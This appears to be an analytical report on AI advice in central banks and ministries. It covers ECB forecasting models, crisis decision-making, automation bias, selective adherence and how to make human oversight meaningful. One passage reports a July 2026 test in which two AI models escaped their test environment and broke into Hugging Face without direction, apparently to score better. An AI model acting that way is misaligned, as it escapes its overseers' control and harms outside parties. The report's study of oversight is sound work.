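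ECB economists use the model to help produce the short-term inflation forecast and to judge the risks around the official projection. They judge these risks by comparing the projection with the model's range. A projection near or below the bottom of the range suggests a considerable chance that inflation will exceed the projection. The economists also have other models and a survey of staff judgement about the risks. Arce and colleagues write that the model tangibly helped to detect risks as they emerged, but they name no interest-rate decision that it changed.

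The evidence for 2025 concerns core inflation, which excludes energy and food. In the second and fourth quarters, the model's range lay mostly or entirely above the official projections, and actual inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. When the projections were nearer the middle of the range, they were also closer to actual inflation.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. If each of the two warnings had been a coin toss, both would have come true one time in four. Two of the model's creators are also among those reporting the result. The model had a timing advantage too, because the ECB makes its projections once a quarter, while staff update the model's forecast several times. For the first quarter of 2025, they ran it in October, November and on 28 January, when the quarter was already under way.

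Lenza and colleagues had tested the model on a longer period and found it slightly more accurate than a linear model for core inflation. For headline inflation, which includes energy and food, it did better in the years of low inflation before and during the pandemic but worse in the Great Recession and its aftermath. It was less accurate than professional forecasters one year ahead but more accurate over shorter periods. Its forecasts were very similar to the staff's own projections. The three economists concluded that the ECB should add it to the existing methods rather than replace them.

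The results for 2025 fit that advice. The model was most useful when it disagreed with the staff, which is possible only if economists produce a staff projection by other means. Economists also have to interpret the disagreement. Arce and colleagues name wages and firms' expectations about their selling prices as the key forces behind the revisions to the 2025 core projections. But Lenza and colleagues had warned that the model's breakdown of a forecast by variable does not capture causes. A governor who hears that wages are driving the risk knows that the model relied on wage data, but she still needs an economist to judge whether wages are the reason.

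### The argument for leaving crises to people

Danielsson argues that people should stay in charge of crises because crises have few precedents, the goals emerge during the event, and mistakes can be catastrophic.

There are few past financial crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which the typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. All crises grow from the same weaknesses: heavy borrowing, a rush for safety under stress, and a system so opaque that firms stop trusting each other. But the details differ each time, and the authorities often learn only afterwards which data they should have watched. In 2008 the crucial data concerned risky American mortgages inside complex securities. Banks had kept the parts of these securities whose risk they modelled badly. Data from calm years can also mislead, because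 banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one.

One objection is that AI can learn from every country's history and from economic theory. At a rate of one crisis year in 43, the OECD's 38 members together average nearly one a year, and a language model has probably processed accounts of most of them. But far fewer of these cases are independent, since the 2008 crisis hit many countries at once. General knowledge is also more useful for warning about heavy borrowing than for identifying the obscure security that will fail next.

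Officials have little experience of crises either. A central banker may face only one in a career. Danielsson grants that people "mess up more often than AI", but argues that they bring a lifetime's knowledge of history, politics and ethics to a situation nobody foresaw. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the example of the Swedish central bank, which in 1992 devised the method of splitting a failing bank into a good one and a bad one. A language model could suggest that method today because it is well known, but this doesn't show that AI would have invented it.

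Such examples also include only successes. Experienced economists and their models both forecast poorly when a shock is new. Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz (2025), in *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, write that the extreme economic swings of the pandemic were almost impossible to forecast in real time. The shortage of precedents is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone's confident forecast in a crisis, but a weak reason to think people forecast better than AI.

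The premise about goals is stronger. A government can decide in advance that no large bank should collapse in disorder, but not who will bear the losses, because that depends on facts and interests that become visible only during the crisis. It may even change the law, as Switzerland did with Credit Suisse. An AI system that keeps pursuing its original objective could produce an excellent plan for a goal that ministers have since abandoned.

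Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a division of labour that partly addresses the problem of uncertain goals. In a crisis, people might set the objectives, while AI might be better at reacting given those objectives. An official could also ask AI for one plan that protects taxpayers, another that protects depositors and a third that keeps credit flowing, and let ministers choose. Officials can therefore use AI advice when goals are uncertain, but people should still decide, because choosing who pays requires political legitimacy, which AI would not gain even by forecasting more accurately than every economist at the bank.

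On catastrophic errors, Danielsson and Uthemann put the direct costs of the worst crises at several trillion dollars. They add that when an authority uses one AI engine for many tasks, the same mistake can affect all of them at once, whereas a single supervisor's mistake usually stays contained.

But delay can also be catastrophic, as Danielsson stresses. According to his slides, the departments that manage banks' cash are already among the banks' largest users of AI. When a shock hits, each bank has to decide whether to stay invested or to sell and withdraw its money, and those that sell first get the best prices. When the investment firm Archegos failed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. He also argues that a private AI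 system is more likely to sell and withdraw money if it predicts that official help won't come in time, so a slow committee could make a crisis more likely.

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game-theoretic model, in which firms choose their actions while anticipating one another's, to predict that AI makes crises faster and more severe. This theoretical prediction has some historical support, since automated selling contributed to the stock market crash of October 1987.

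If a decision must be made quickly, that is an argument for automation more than for AI judgement. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) recommend that central banks set up AI-to-AI links and develop "triggered facilities", which could include emergency lending that starts once market conditions cross a set threshold. Officials would choose the threshold while markets are calm and there is time to debate it, and the facility could then follow a simple rule. If the threshold is too low, the central bank will lend on false alarms, and if it is too high, help will come late. Banks that know the threshold may also take more risk because they expect help. Such a facility can supply cash within minutes, but ministers still have to meet to decide who takes the losses.

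### How far the boundary has moved since 2023

In forecasting, the use of AI has changed more than its ability. The ECB's method dates from 2006, and the bank was already using the model when Danielsson wrote his column. It has since extended the approach. Eraslan and colleagues still called machine learning for forecasting economic growth experimental in 2025, but Arce and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the bank had recently added the forest model to its tools for nowcasting GDP. This record is for a specialised model that economists built, tested and compared with their own projections, so it is not evidence that a chatbot can forecast inflation.

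AI has advanced much further on long tasks that it carries out alone. Danielsson's slides describe a July 2026 test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Two models found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no person directing them. In 2023 Danielsson had written that people have the advantage in a crisis partly because the set of possible actions is unknown. That reason is weaker now that AI systems can find and carry out actions that nobody gave them.

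The same incident supports his older worry about objectives. The models apparently attacked a real company to do better in a test, much as EURISKO sank its own ships to win a game. Hacking also gives quick feedback, because a break-in either works or fails. A central bank that lends to a struggling bank may wait years to learn whether it was right, and even then economists may disagree.

Danielsson's position has softened only a little. In 2023 he wrote that AI was at a disadvantage in crises, and in August 2026 he wrote that it has "no inherent advantages" in them. The length and difficulty of a task are now a weaker guide to whether AI can help with it than they were three years ago. It matters more whether the people in charge agree on the goal and can check the result in time to correct a mistake. More capable models may help with the checking, but they can't settle a dispute between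 ministers over who should pay for a failed bank.

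## Relying on AI advice too much, too little or selectively

Even on questions that suit AI, some advice will be wrong, so an official has to decide whether to act on each piece of it. Reliance is how far her decision follows the advice. It is appropriate when she follows good advice and rejects bad advice, so her acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of whether she relies on AI appropriately. An official who accepts 90 out of 100 pieces of advice may have rejected the ten bad ones or ten good ones.

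### Three ways to misjudge advice

Automation bias means following a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a central bank governor has both a model's estimate that the economy is currently growing normally and a report from the bank's regional offices that orders have collapsed. She shows automation bias if she follows the estimate because it came from a model, but she would have made only an ordinary mistake if the report had not yet arrived.

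Algorithm aversion is when people reject a system's advice even though it is more accurate than their own judgement. A head of forecasting might drop the nowcast after one bad quarter and go back to staff estimates, even though these have larger errors on average. Experiments in business research have found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after similar mistakes.

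Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. For example, a minister who wants to close a training scheme might accept, without checking, an AI summary of the evidence whose conclusion is that the scheme doesn't work. A month later, he might send back a more favourable update for checking, although it would have been sensible to check both.

One decision is rarely enough to tell whether an official relies on AI advice too much, too little or selectively. If a minister accepts one AI summary and sends back another, the first decision could look like automation bias and the second like algorithm aversion. Selective reliance can be identified only by comparing several decisions and knowing what the minister believed before reading the advice.

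Workload also affects how much people rely on automated advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance to how people divide their limited attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. Most ministers regularly work under these conditions.

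### When review improves accuracy

It seems obvious that a second look can only help, but a reviewer can also reject advice that was right. Let the advice be right with probability a. The reviewer rejects a share d of the wrong advice and replaces it with the right answer. She also wrongly rejects a share f of the right advice, which turns a right answer into a wrong one. Without her, the institution is right with probability a. With her, it is right with probability

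a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d.

The first part is the right advice that she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong advice that she corrects. Subtracting a gives the change that she makes, (1 − a)d − af, so review improves accuracy only if

(1 − a)d > af.

If AI advice is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 30% of the wrong advice and wrongly rejects 5% of the right advice lowers accuracy to 88.5%. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of the wrong ones but replaces 45 of the right ones with wrong answers, which leaves 885 right answers. To break even while still rejecting 5% of the right advice, the reviewer would have to correct 45% of the wrong advice.

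The reviewer is six times as likely to reject a wrong note as a right one, but she still does worse than no review because she sees nine right notes for every wrong one. The same condition can be written as d/f > a/(1 − a), so the ratio of her rejection rates for wrong and right notes, d/f, must rise quickly as the advice improves.

| Share of advice that is right | Share of wrong advice she must correct, if she wrongly rejects 5% of right advice |
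|---|---|
| 60% | 7.5% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

More reviewers don't necessarily improve accuracy. If the 885 right notes and 115 wrong ones go to a second reviewer with the same habits, accuracy drops again, to about 0.875. In practice she would probably do worse, because the errors that remain after a first check tend to be harder to catch. The long chain of clearances that Greenway described could therefore make accurate advice slightly less accurate at every step.

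When AI advice is 90% accurate, a reviewer who approves everything does better than one who corrects 30% of the wrong advice but spoils 5% of the correct advice. This is a poor argument for automation bias, because the accuracy of the advice can change. If it drops to 60% in a crisis, the reviewer who makes corrections raises accuracy to 69%, while the one who approves everything leaves it at 60%. Officials who have stopped checking by then are exposed to what Danielsson calls wrong-way risk.

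Selective adherence lowers accuracy far more in this calculation. Suppose half of all notes are unwelcome to a minister, and he rejects half of those, whether they are right or wrong. He then rejects 25% of both the right and the wrong advice. Even if he always finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong note, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70. Because he still accepts three notes out of four, his behaviour could easily look like healthy scepticism.

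### When one mistake costs more than another

So far every mistake has counted the same. Let M be the cost of acting on wrong advice, and N the cost of wrongly rejecting right advice. Review then reduces the expected cost if

(1 − a)d × M > af × N.

For the reviewer in the first example, the left side is 0.03M and the right side is 0.045N. She lowers accuracy, but she is still worth having if acting on wrong advice is more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

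A bank supervisor might use an AI system that reports whether banks are sound. If she wrongly rejects a report that a bank is sound, she orders an unnecessary inspection, but if she accepts a false one, the bank may fail. If a failure costs 20 times as much as an inspection, her review saves on average 0.6 of an inspection's cost per report and wastes 0.045, so review is clearly worthwhile.

If the same system, with the same accuracy, warns that a bank is in trouble, acting on a false warning leads to one unnecessary inspection, while dismissing a true one may let the bank fail. The same reviewer saves 0.03 and loses 0.9, thirty times as much. An official should therefore need much stronger grounds to dismiss a warning than to question a reassurance, but a busy official might naturally do the opposite because a reassurance requires no action.

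In practice, warnings are often false alarms, which changes the result again. If only one warning in five is true, the reviewer saves 0.24 and loses 0.20, so review is barely worthwhile. The result depends on how often the system's warnings are correct, which its overall accuracy may not show.

The formula treats a forecast as either right or wrong, although forecasts are usually off by some amount. It also leaves out the time reviewing takes and the legal duty an institution may have to review advice whatever the effect on accuracy. A governor will seldom know her own d and f. But the formula does show that a person's review is not evidence of better advice unless somebody has some idea of how well that person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

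### Automation bias among Dutch citizens and civil servants

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports the best-known experiments on these errors in government. The experiments did not show that officials defer to algorithms, though the paper is easy to cite as proof that they do because its subtitle names both automation bias and selective adherence.

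Participants played members of a Dutch school board who had to let go one of three teachers on trial contracts. For each teacher they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that human consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe.

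| Experiment | Participants | Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | Followed the score when it came from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences in the first two experiments could easily be due to chance. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the human experts, which looks more like algorithm aversion. These civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the result to the scandal. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller and no longer significant (6.9% against 8.8%), which fits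 this explanation.

The strength of this design is its comparison with human experts, which isolates the effect of the adviser being a machine. The comparison also narrows the conclusion, because someone who trusts every number too much, whoever produced it, would not count as showing automation bias. The task also had no correct answer. If the score really was 95% accurate, the large majority who overrode it may have relied on it too little, whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants.

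There is also reason to expect different results today. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that automation bias is well documented in aviation and healthcare, where staff have routinely used reliable systems for years, and they expected officials to defer more as they gained similar experience. Their participants made one decision with an unfamiliar system, well before ChatGPT was released, whereas AI assistants are now common in public offices.

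### Selective adherence in the same experiments

The second experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typical Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score and dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

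This is the paper's main evidence for selective adherence, and it isn't strong. The result passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had announced in advance. The gap also came mostly from advice by human experts:

| Source of the score | Dismissed the low scorer with a Dutch name | Dismissed the low scorer with a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
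| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |

The difference between the two rows is one percentage point and could be chance, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the bias occurs with both sources and that algorithms don't make it worse. That is a fair reading of their test, but it makes the experiment weak evidence of how people treat algorithms in particular.

The civil servants did not show the bias. They were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name (5.0% against 8.3%). They may have learned from the scandal to watch for discrimination. They may also have given the answers they thought looked best, since the survey panel belonged to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc prefer the first explanation, but they cannot say how long the effect lasts.

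Some evidence from real decisions suggests the opposite. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where a 2011 reform required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. Judges released more defendants at first, but the effect had almost disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Stevenson compared records from before and after the reform, so she could not control for other causes as well as an experimenter could, but her subjects were experienced judges with real authority.

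### Police officers and their professional judgement

Officials' beliefs can affect how they treat advice even when those beliefs are not prejudices. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'* (2023), tested how police officers respond when an AI recommendation contradicts their professional experience. They gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. The researchers had learned from interviews which place officers would favour. For example, cash machine robbers nearly always head for the motorway in fast cars. Some recommendations matched the officers' judgement and some contradicted it, and some came with a one-sentence explanation.

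Officers rated how far they trusted each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation significantly more, by about 0.4 points, when it agreed with their own judgement. Explanations had no significant effect on trust. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, though this link was only just significant.

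Selten and colleagues write that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought, but trust in the contradictory recommendations was still above the middle of the scale. It is debatable whether the lower trust was an error, because an officer who knows where robbers usually go has evidence against a recommendation to go the other way and should trust it somewhat less. Neither location was the correct one, so the experiment cannot separate sensible doubt from stubbornness. It does suggest that AI advice will seldom correct a mistaken belief that officers share, and that they will seldom notice when advice they already agree with is wrong.

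*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) also found that explanations didn't help. In its study of predictive policing, with 180 lay people and 12 police officers, no form of explanation led participants to trust the system when they should and distrust it when they should. Many showed confirmation bias instead. Twelve officers are too few to say much about the police.

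Interviews with front-line officials also suggest that blind deference is uncommon. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials about algorithmic tools and found that they most often combined the tool with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. Interviews can miss deference, however, because people who have stopped checking may not notice, and few professionals like to admit it.

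### Whether people and AI do better together

Most of these experiments measured whether people followed the advice, but other studies have measured whether they ended up with better answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual results, so a g of 0.5 means a difference of half a standard deviation.

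People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The first comparison is relevant when a person will decide in any case, as a governor will, and it favours giving her the advice. The second is closer to the question of whether a human check improves an AI forecast.

The average hides a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the pooled studies, in which the AI was equally accurate, illustrate this:

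| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, the people classifying birds had to correct at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and more if they also overrode some of its right answers. With the hotel reviews, people overrode at least 5% of the AI's right answers, and probably many more, since the mistakes they corrected must have offset some of the harm.

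Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Their reasoning is sound. A reviewer who always follows the AI is as accurate as the AI, and one who never does is as accurate as she would be alone. She can do better than both only by recognizing when to follow the AI and when to follow her own view, which requires knowing the subject.

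Results also varied by type of task. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the result was positive but could have been due to chance (g = 0.19). Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as is usual with a policy note. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion.

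### What studies of language models add

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older than today's language models. The same three researchers have now repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern barely changed, with people using AI doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

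The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step, which they acknowledge is not a formal test of reliability. They included only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the models are probably older than the ones officials use now. Still, the new studies hardly overlap with the old ones, so it is unlikely that both sets are wrong in the same direction.

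Some details differ from the 2024 findings. AI explanations and dividing the task between person and machine were now both associated with larger gains over people working alone. But the large advantage over people alone appeared only where the AI outperformed them. The most encouraging finding of 2024, that people who are better than the AI gain a lot from it, may therefore not hold for language models. These comparisons are exploratory, and experiments that offer explanations may also differ from others in many other ways.

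*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants, who answered questions designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers varied. Accurate advice improved their performance, but faulty advice lowered it below that of people who had no AI. Consulting the assistant also made participants more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own judgement.

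This looks like the automation bias that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find. One likely reason for the difference is that the school board members had the contrary evidence in front of them, in the next row of the table, and most of them used it, while Shaw and Nave's participants had to produce it themselves by working out the problem. People reading a policy note are often closer to the position of Shaw and Nave's participants, because whoever drafted the note has already turned the evidence into a single argument. The two studies also differ in the type of AI, the task and the year, so this explanation is only a guess.

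AI advice may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. This could be a problem in policy work, where "we don't know yet" is sometimes the best answer a specialist can give. The AI advice may also omit uncertainties.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food benefits, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer routine factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. A caseworker can check such an answer by looking up the rule. Checking is harder when advice covers many subjects. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that a language model writes about all of them in the same voice, so a reader who cannot verify the advice on each subject has little basis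 for judging it.

### How far the findings apply to ministers and governors

None of the individual experiments above gave AI advice to ministers, central bank governors or their boards. The closest evidence comes from the records of the Kentucky judges and the survey of civil servants, who came from national ministries, local government, defence and the police. But the civil servants answered a question about one teacher's contract, which is a very different decision from setting an interest rate.

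Selective adherence is the finding most likely to apply to senior officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc build on earlier research, some of it on politicians, in which public decision-makers gave more weight to information that agreed with their beliefs and disputed information that did not. Senior officials tend to have firm views, which they have often stated in public. A governor who has said for months that inflation is temporary has more to lose from accepting a contrary forecast than a police officer has from driving to the wrong road. However, the experiments tested people deciding alone. Boards contain people who disagree, and a colleague may object to evidence that a governor accepts too easily.

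The absence of automation bias in the Dutch results is much less likely to carry over to ministers. The participants encountered an unfamiliar system once and had the contrary evidence on the same page. A minister reads dozens of papers in a hurry, from a source that has usually been reliable, after others have removed most of the unresolved points. Older research on pilots and doctors suggests that people would defer more under those conditions, so the Dutch results are not a reason to worry less about ministers.

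Senior officials do not always review AI advice well either. A governor knows more than her staff about the bank's aims and what parliament will accept, but often less about the data behind a forecast. The 2024 analysis suggests that her review would improve accuracy on matters she knows better than the AI and might reduce it on others. She therefore has good reason to ask a specialist before overruling a technical estimate.

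A senior official who does not know that AI produced part of a note cannot trust or distrust the AI, because she believes an economist wrote it. An analyst had already decided to rely on the AI, perhaps accepting a paragraph without much thought. The experiments on ordinary participants are a much closer match for the analyst, who works alone at a screen with an assistant that answers at once.

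## What makes human oversight more than a formality

Human oversight of AI advice can involve very different jobs. A person may approve each output, watch a running system and step in when it fails, or set the system's objectives and review its results in bulk.

### What each model of oversight can catch

Approving each output, often called "human in the loop", is the natural model for policy notes because people already clear them one at a time. A reviewer can catch errors that are visible on the page, such as an unemployment rate that differs from the official release, but she will usually miss a study that the chatbot never found or an option that nobody listed. Because she sees one note at a time, she also may not notice if the chatbot has understated risks in every note for months.

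Monitoring suits a system that runs continuously, such as a nowcast that updates every day. A statistician who watches it can switch it off when a broken data feed makes the economy appear to shrink by 40%, but he will probably miss a forecast that is wrong but plausible. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails in an obvious way. A monitor also has little time to intervene when a system gives advice, because the advice starts to influence the governor as soon as she reads it.

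To review results in aggregate, a central bank's head of forecasting might decide which errors matter most and then compare a year of the model's forecasts with what happened. The comparison might show that its inflation forecasts are nearly always 0.2 points too low, which nobody could learn from a single forecast, but the bank will already have used those forecasts. Much policy advice, such as a recommendation to merge two agencies, has no outcome to compare it with. Reviewers can still count faults across many pieces of such advice, such as citations to documents that don't exist.

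*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several layers of oversight. People who check single outputs refer problems they can't fix to people who look for patterns and can redesign or retrain the system. Compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. In a ministry, an official who finds an invented citation in a note would correct it and tell the team that runs the AI assistant, so that the team could search other notes for the same fault. For systems in which many AI components interact, Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible and developers may need to build in limits beforehand.

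### Ben Green's argument against relying on reviewers

All these models assume the person can do the job. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that make this assumption. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies call for.

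An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion is a stronger safeguard, but Green cites evidence that people use it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges do override risk assessment tools, but often to detain defendants the tools recommended releasing. Policies on meaningful oversight also call for reviewers to understand the algorithm and weigh all other relevant information, but Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

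He concludes that these policies do harm because the promise of a human reviewer makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt, and the reviewer takes the blame when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the people operating it, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

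### Whether the evidence covers experts with time and authority

Green has good grounds for saying that the policies assume oversight works. He found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that it does, and that when they mention research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to express doubts. His 41 documents are not a representative sample, though. Ten concern American risk assessment tools that he included because they were controversial.

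Green's claim about people's abilities is harder to extend to a central bank. Judges have authority and legal training, but whether they made matters worse by detaining more people depends partly on how one weighs liberty against the risk of another crime. The racial disparity in their overrides, as in Kentucky, is much harder to defend. There is also a counterexample in Allegheny County, where an evaluation found that child-welfare staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green mentions this only in passing, although the staff were doing their ordinary work.

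Expertise alone is not enough to make oversight effective. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience, even though they had the image in front of them. In another experiment, with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations that came with a simple explanation lowered the accuracy of their treatment choices.

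These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not that expert review is useless. Neither put experts in a position like that of an economist who has half a day to check one forecast and is free to reject it. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people who were better than the AI at a task also improved on its results. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule. Green's practical conclusion, that an agency should presume oversight is ineffective until it has evidence that it works, is easier to accept.

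Green's claim that oversight policies legitimise faulty systems is causal, and the support for it is mostly statements by officials and courts. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any decision. This criticism of the court is fair, but it applies less to policy advice, since a ministry may use AI simply to produce the same note faster. Such examples also cannot show that agencies would have given up their tools without the promise of a human reviewer. The shifting of blame is better documented, at least in Detroit, where the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

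### Institutional oversight

Green proposes a remedy he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it must publish a report justifying the algorithm, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve the report.

The report has to show that the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the others, he considers how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. By trustworthy he means that it has done well in rigorous and transparent tests, not that people trust it.

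| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, wholly or mostly | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

A short-term inflation forecast is close to what Green calls a pure prediction problem, so a well-tested model could do most of the forecasting. An interest-rate decision also involves weighing inflation against jobs, so people should make it, and the central bank would need evidence that the AI advice improves their decisions.

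The agency must also show that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests quick experiments with lay people, then experiments with practitioners, and continued monitoring after adoption because people's habits change. A central bank could give its economists forecasts for past quarters, some deliberately altered, and measure how often they reject the altered and the unaltered ones. Those two rejection rates determine whether review improves accuracy.

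Testing how well staff catch a model's errors works best for a specialised model that stays the same for years. A language model has many uses, and the next upgrade can make the test results out of date. An institution would probably have to test staff on a few common tasks, such as summarising evidence for a minister, and repeat the tests after major upgrades.

Public approval is also easier for some bodies than for others. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. If a parliament had to approve a central bank's forecasting tools, it might gain influence over the forecasts, which the bank's independence is supposed to prevent. Publishing the report and answering comments, as American federal agencies do with proposed regulations, would carry less of that risk and keep the individual notes confidential.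 The EDPS likewise recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. Institutional oversight is still a proposal, however, and Green supports it more with arguments than with results.

### The conditions for meaningful oversight

Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the knowledge, time, information and authority to change the outcome, and is willing to use them. The EDPS adopts a similar list from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues, which covers whether reviewers can intervene, have the relevant information, are free to override the system, and have intentions that fit their role. Gaube and colleagues break the task down further, because a reviewer may have a warning sign in front of her without noticing it, or notice it without understanding it.

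In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described why it is difficult to guarantee that overseers know enough to check a system. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check the machine. Green and the EDPS both quote her view that this is an impossible task, though for policy advice it is only partly so. An economist may be unable to recompute a forecast from 60 variables, but she can know that the data omit a large wage settlement from last week. Training should include examples of the system's failures, because experiencing failures during training reduced automation bias in research the EDPS cites.

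The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Checking whether a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law, to use the EDPS's example. An official can check a quoted growth figure in a minute, but she may need a day to judge whether the figure supports a tax cut. AI can add to the time pressure by producing drafts faster than anyone can review them. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports that people in his research came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors.

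The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the AI system. If she has only the note and the assistant's summary of the evidence, she can check whether they agree but not whether either is right. A second reviewer adds most when he reaches his own view before seeing hers. The EDPS calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle"; in the sequential form, one person checks another's decision. Most policy papers are cleared sequentially, so each reader starts from a text that colleagues have already accepted.

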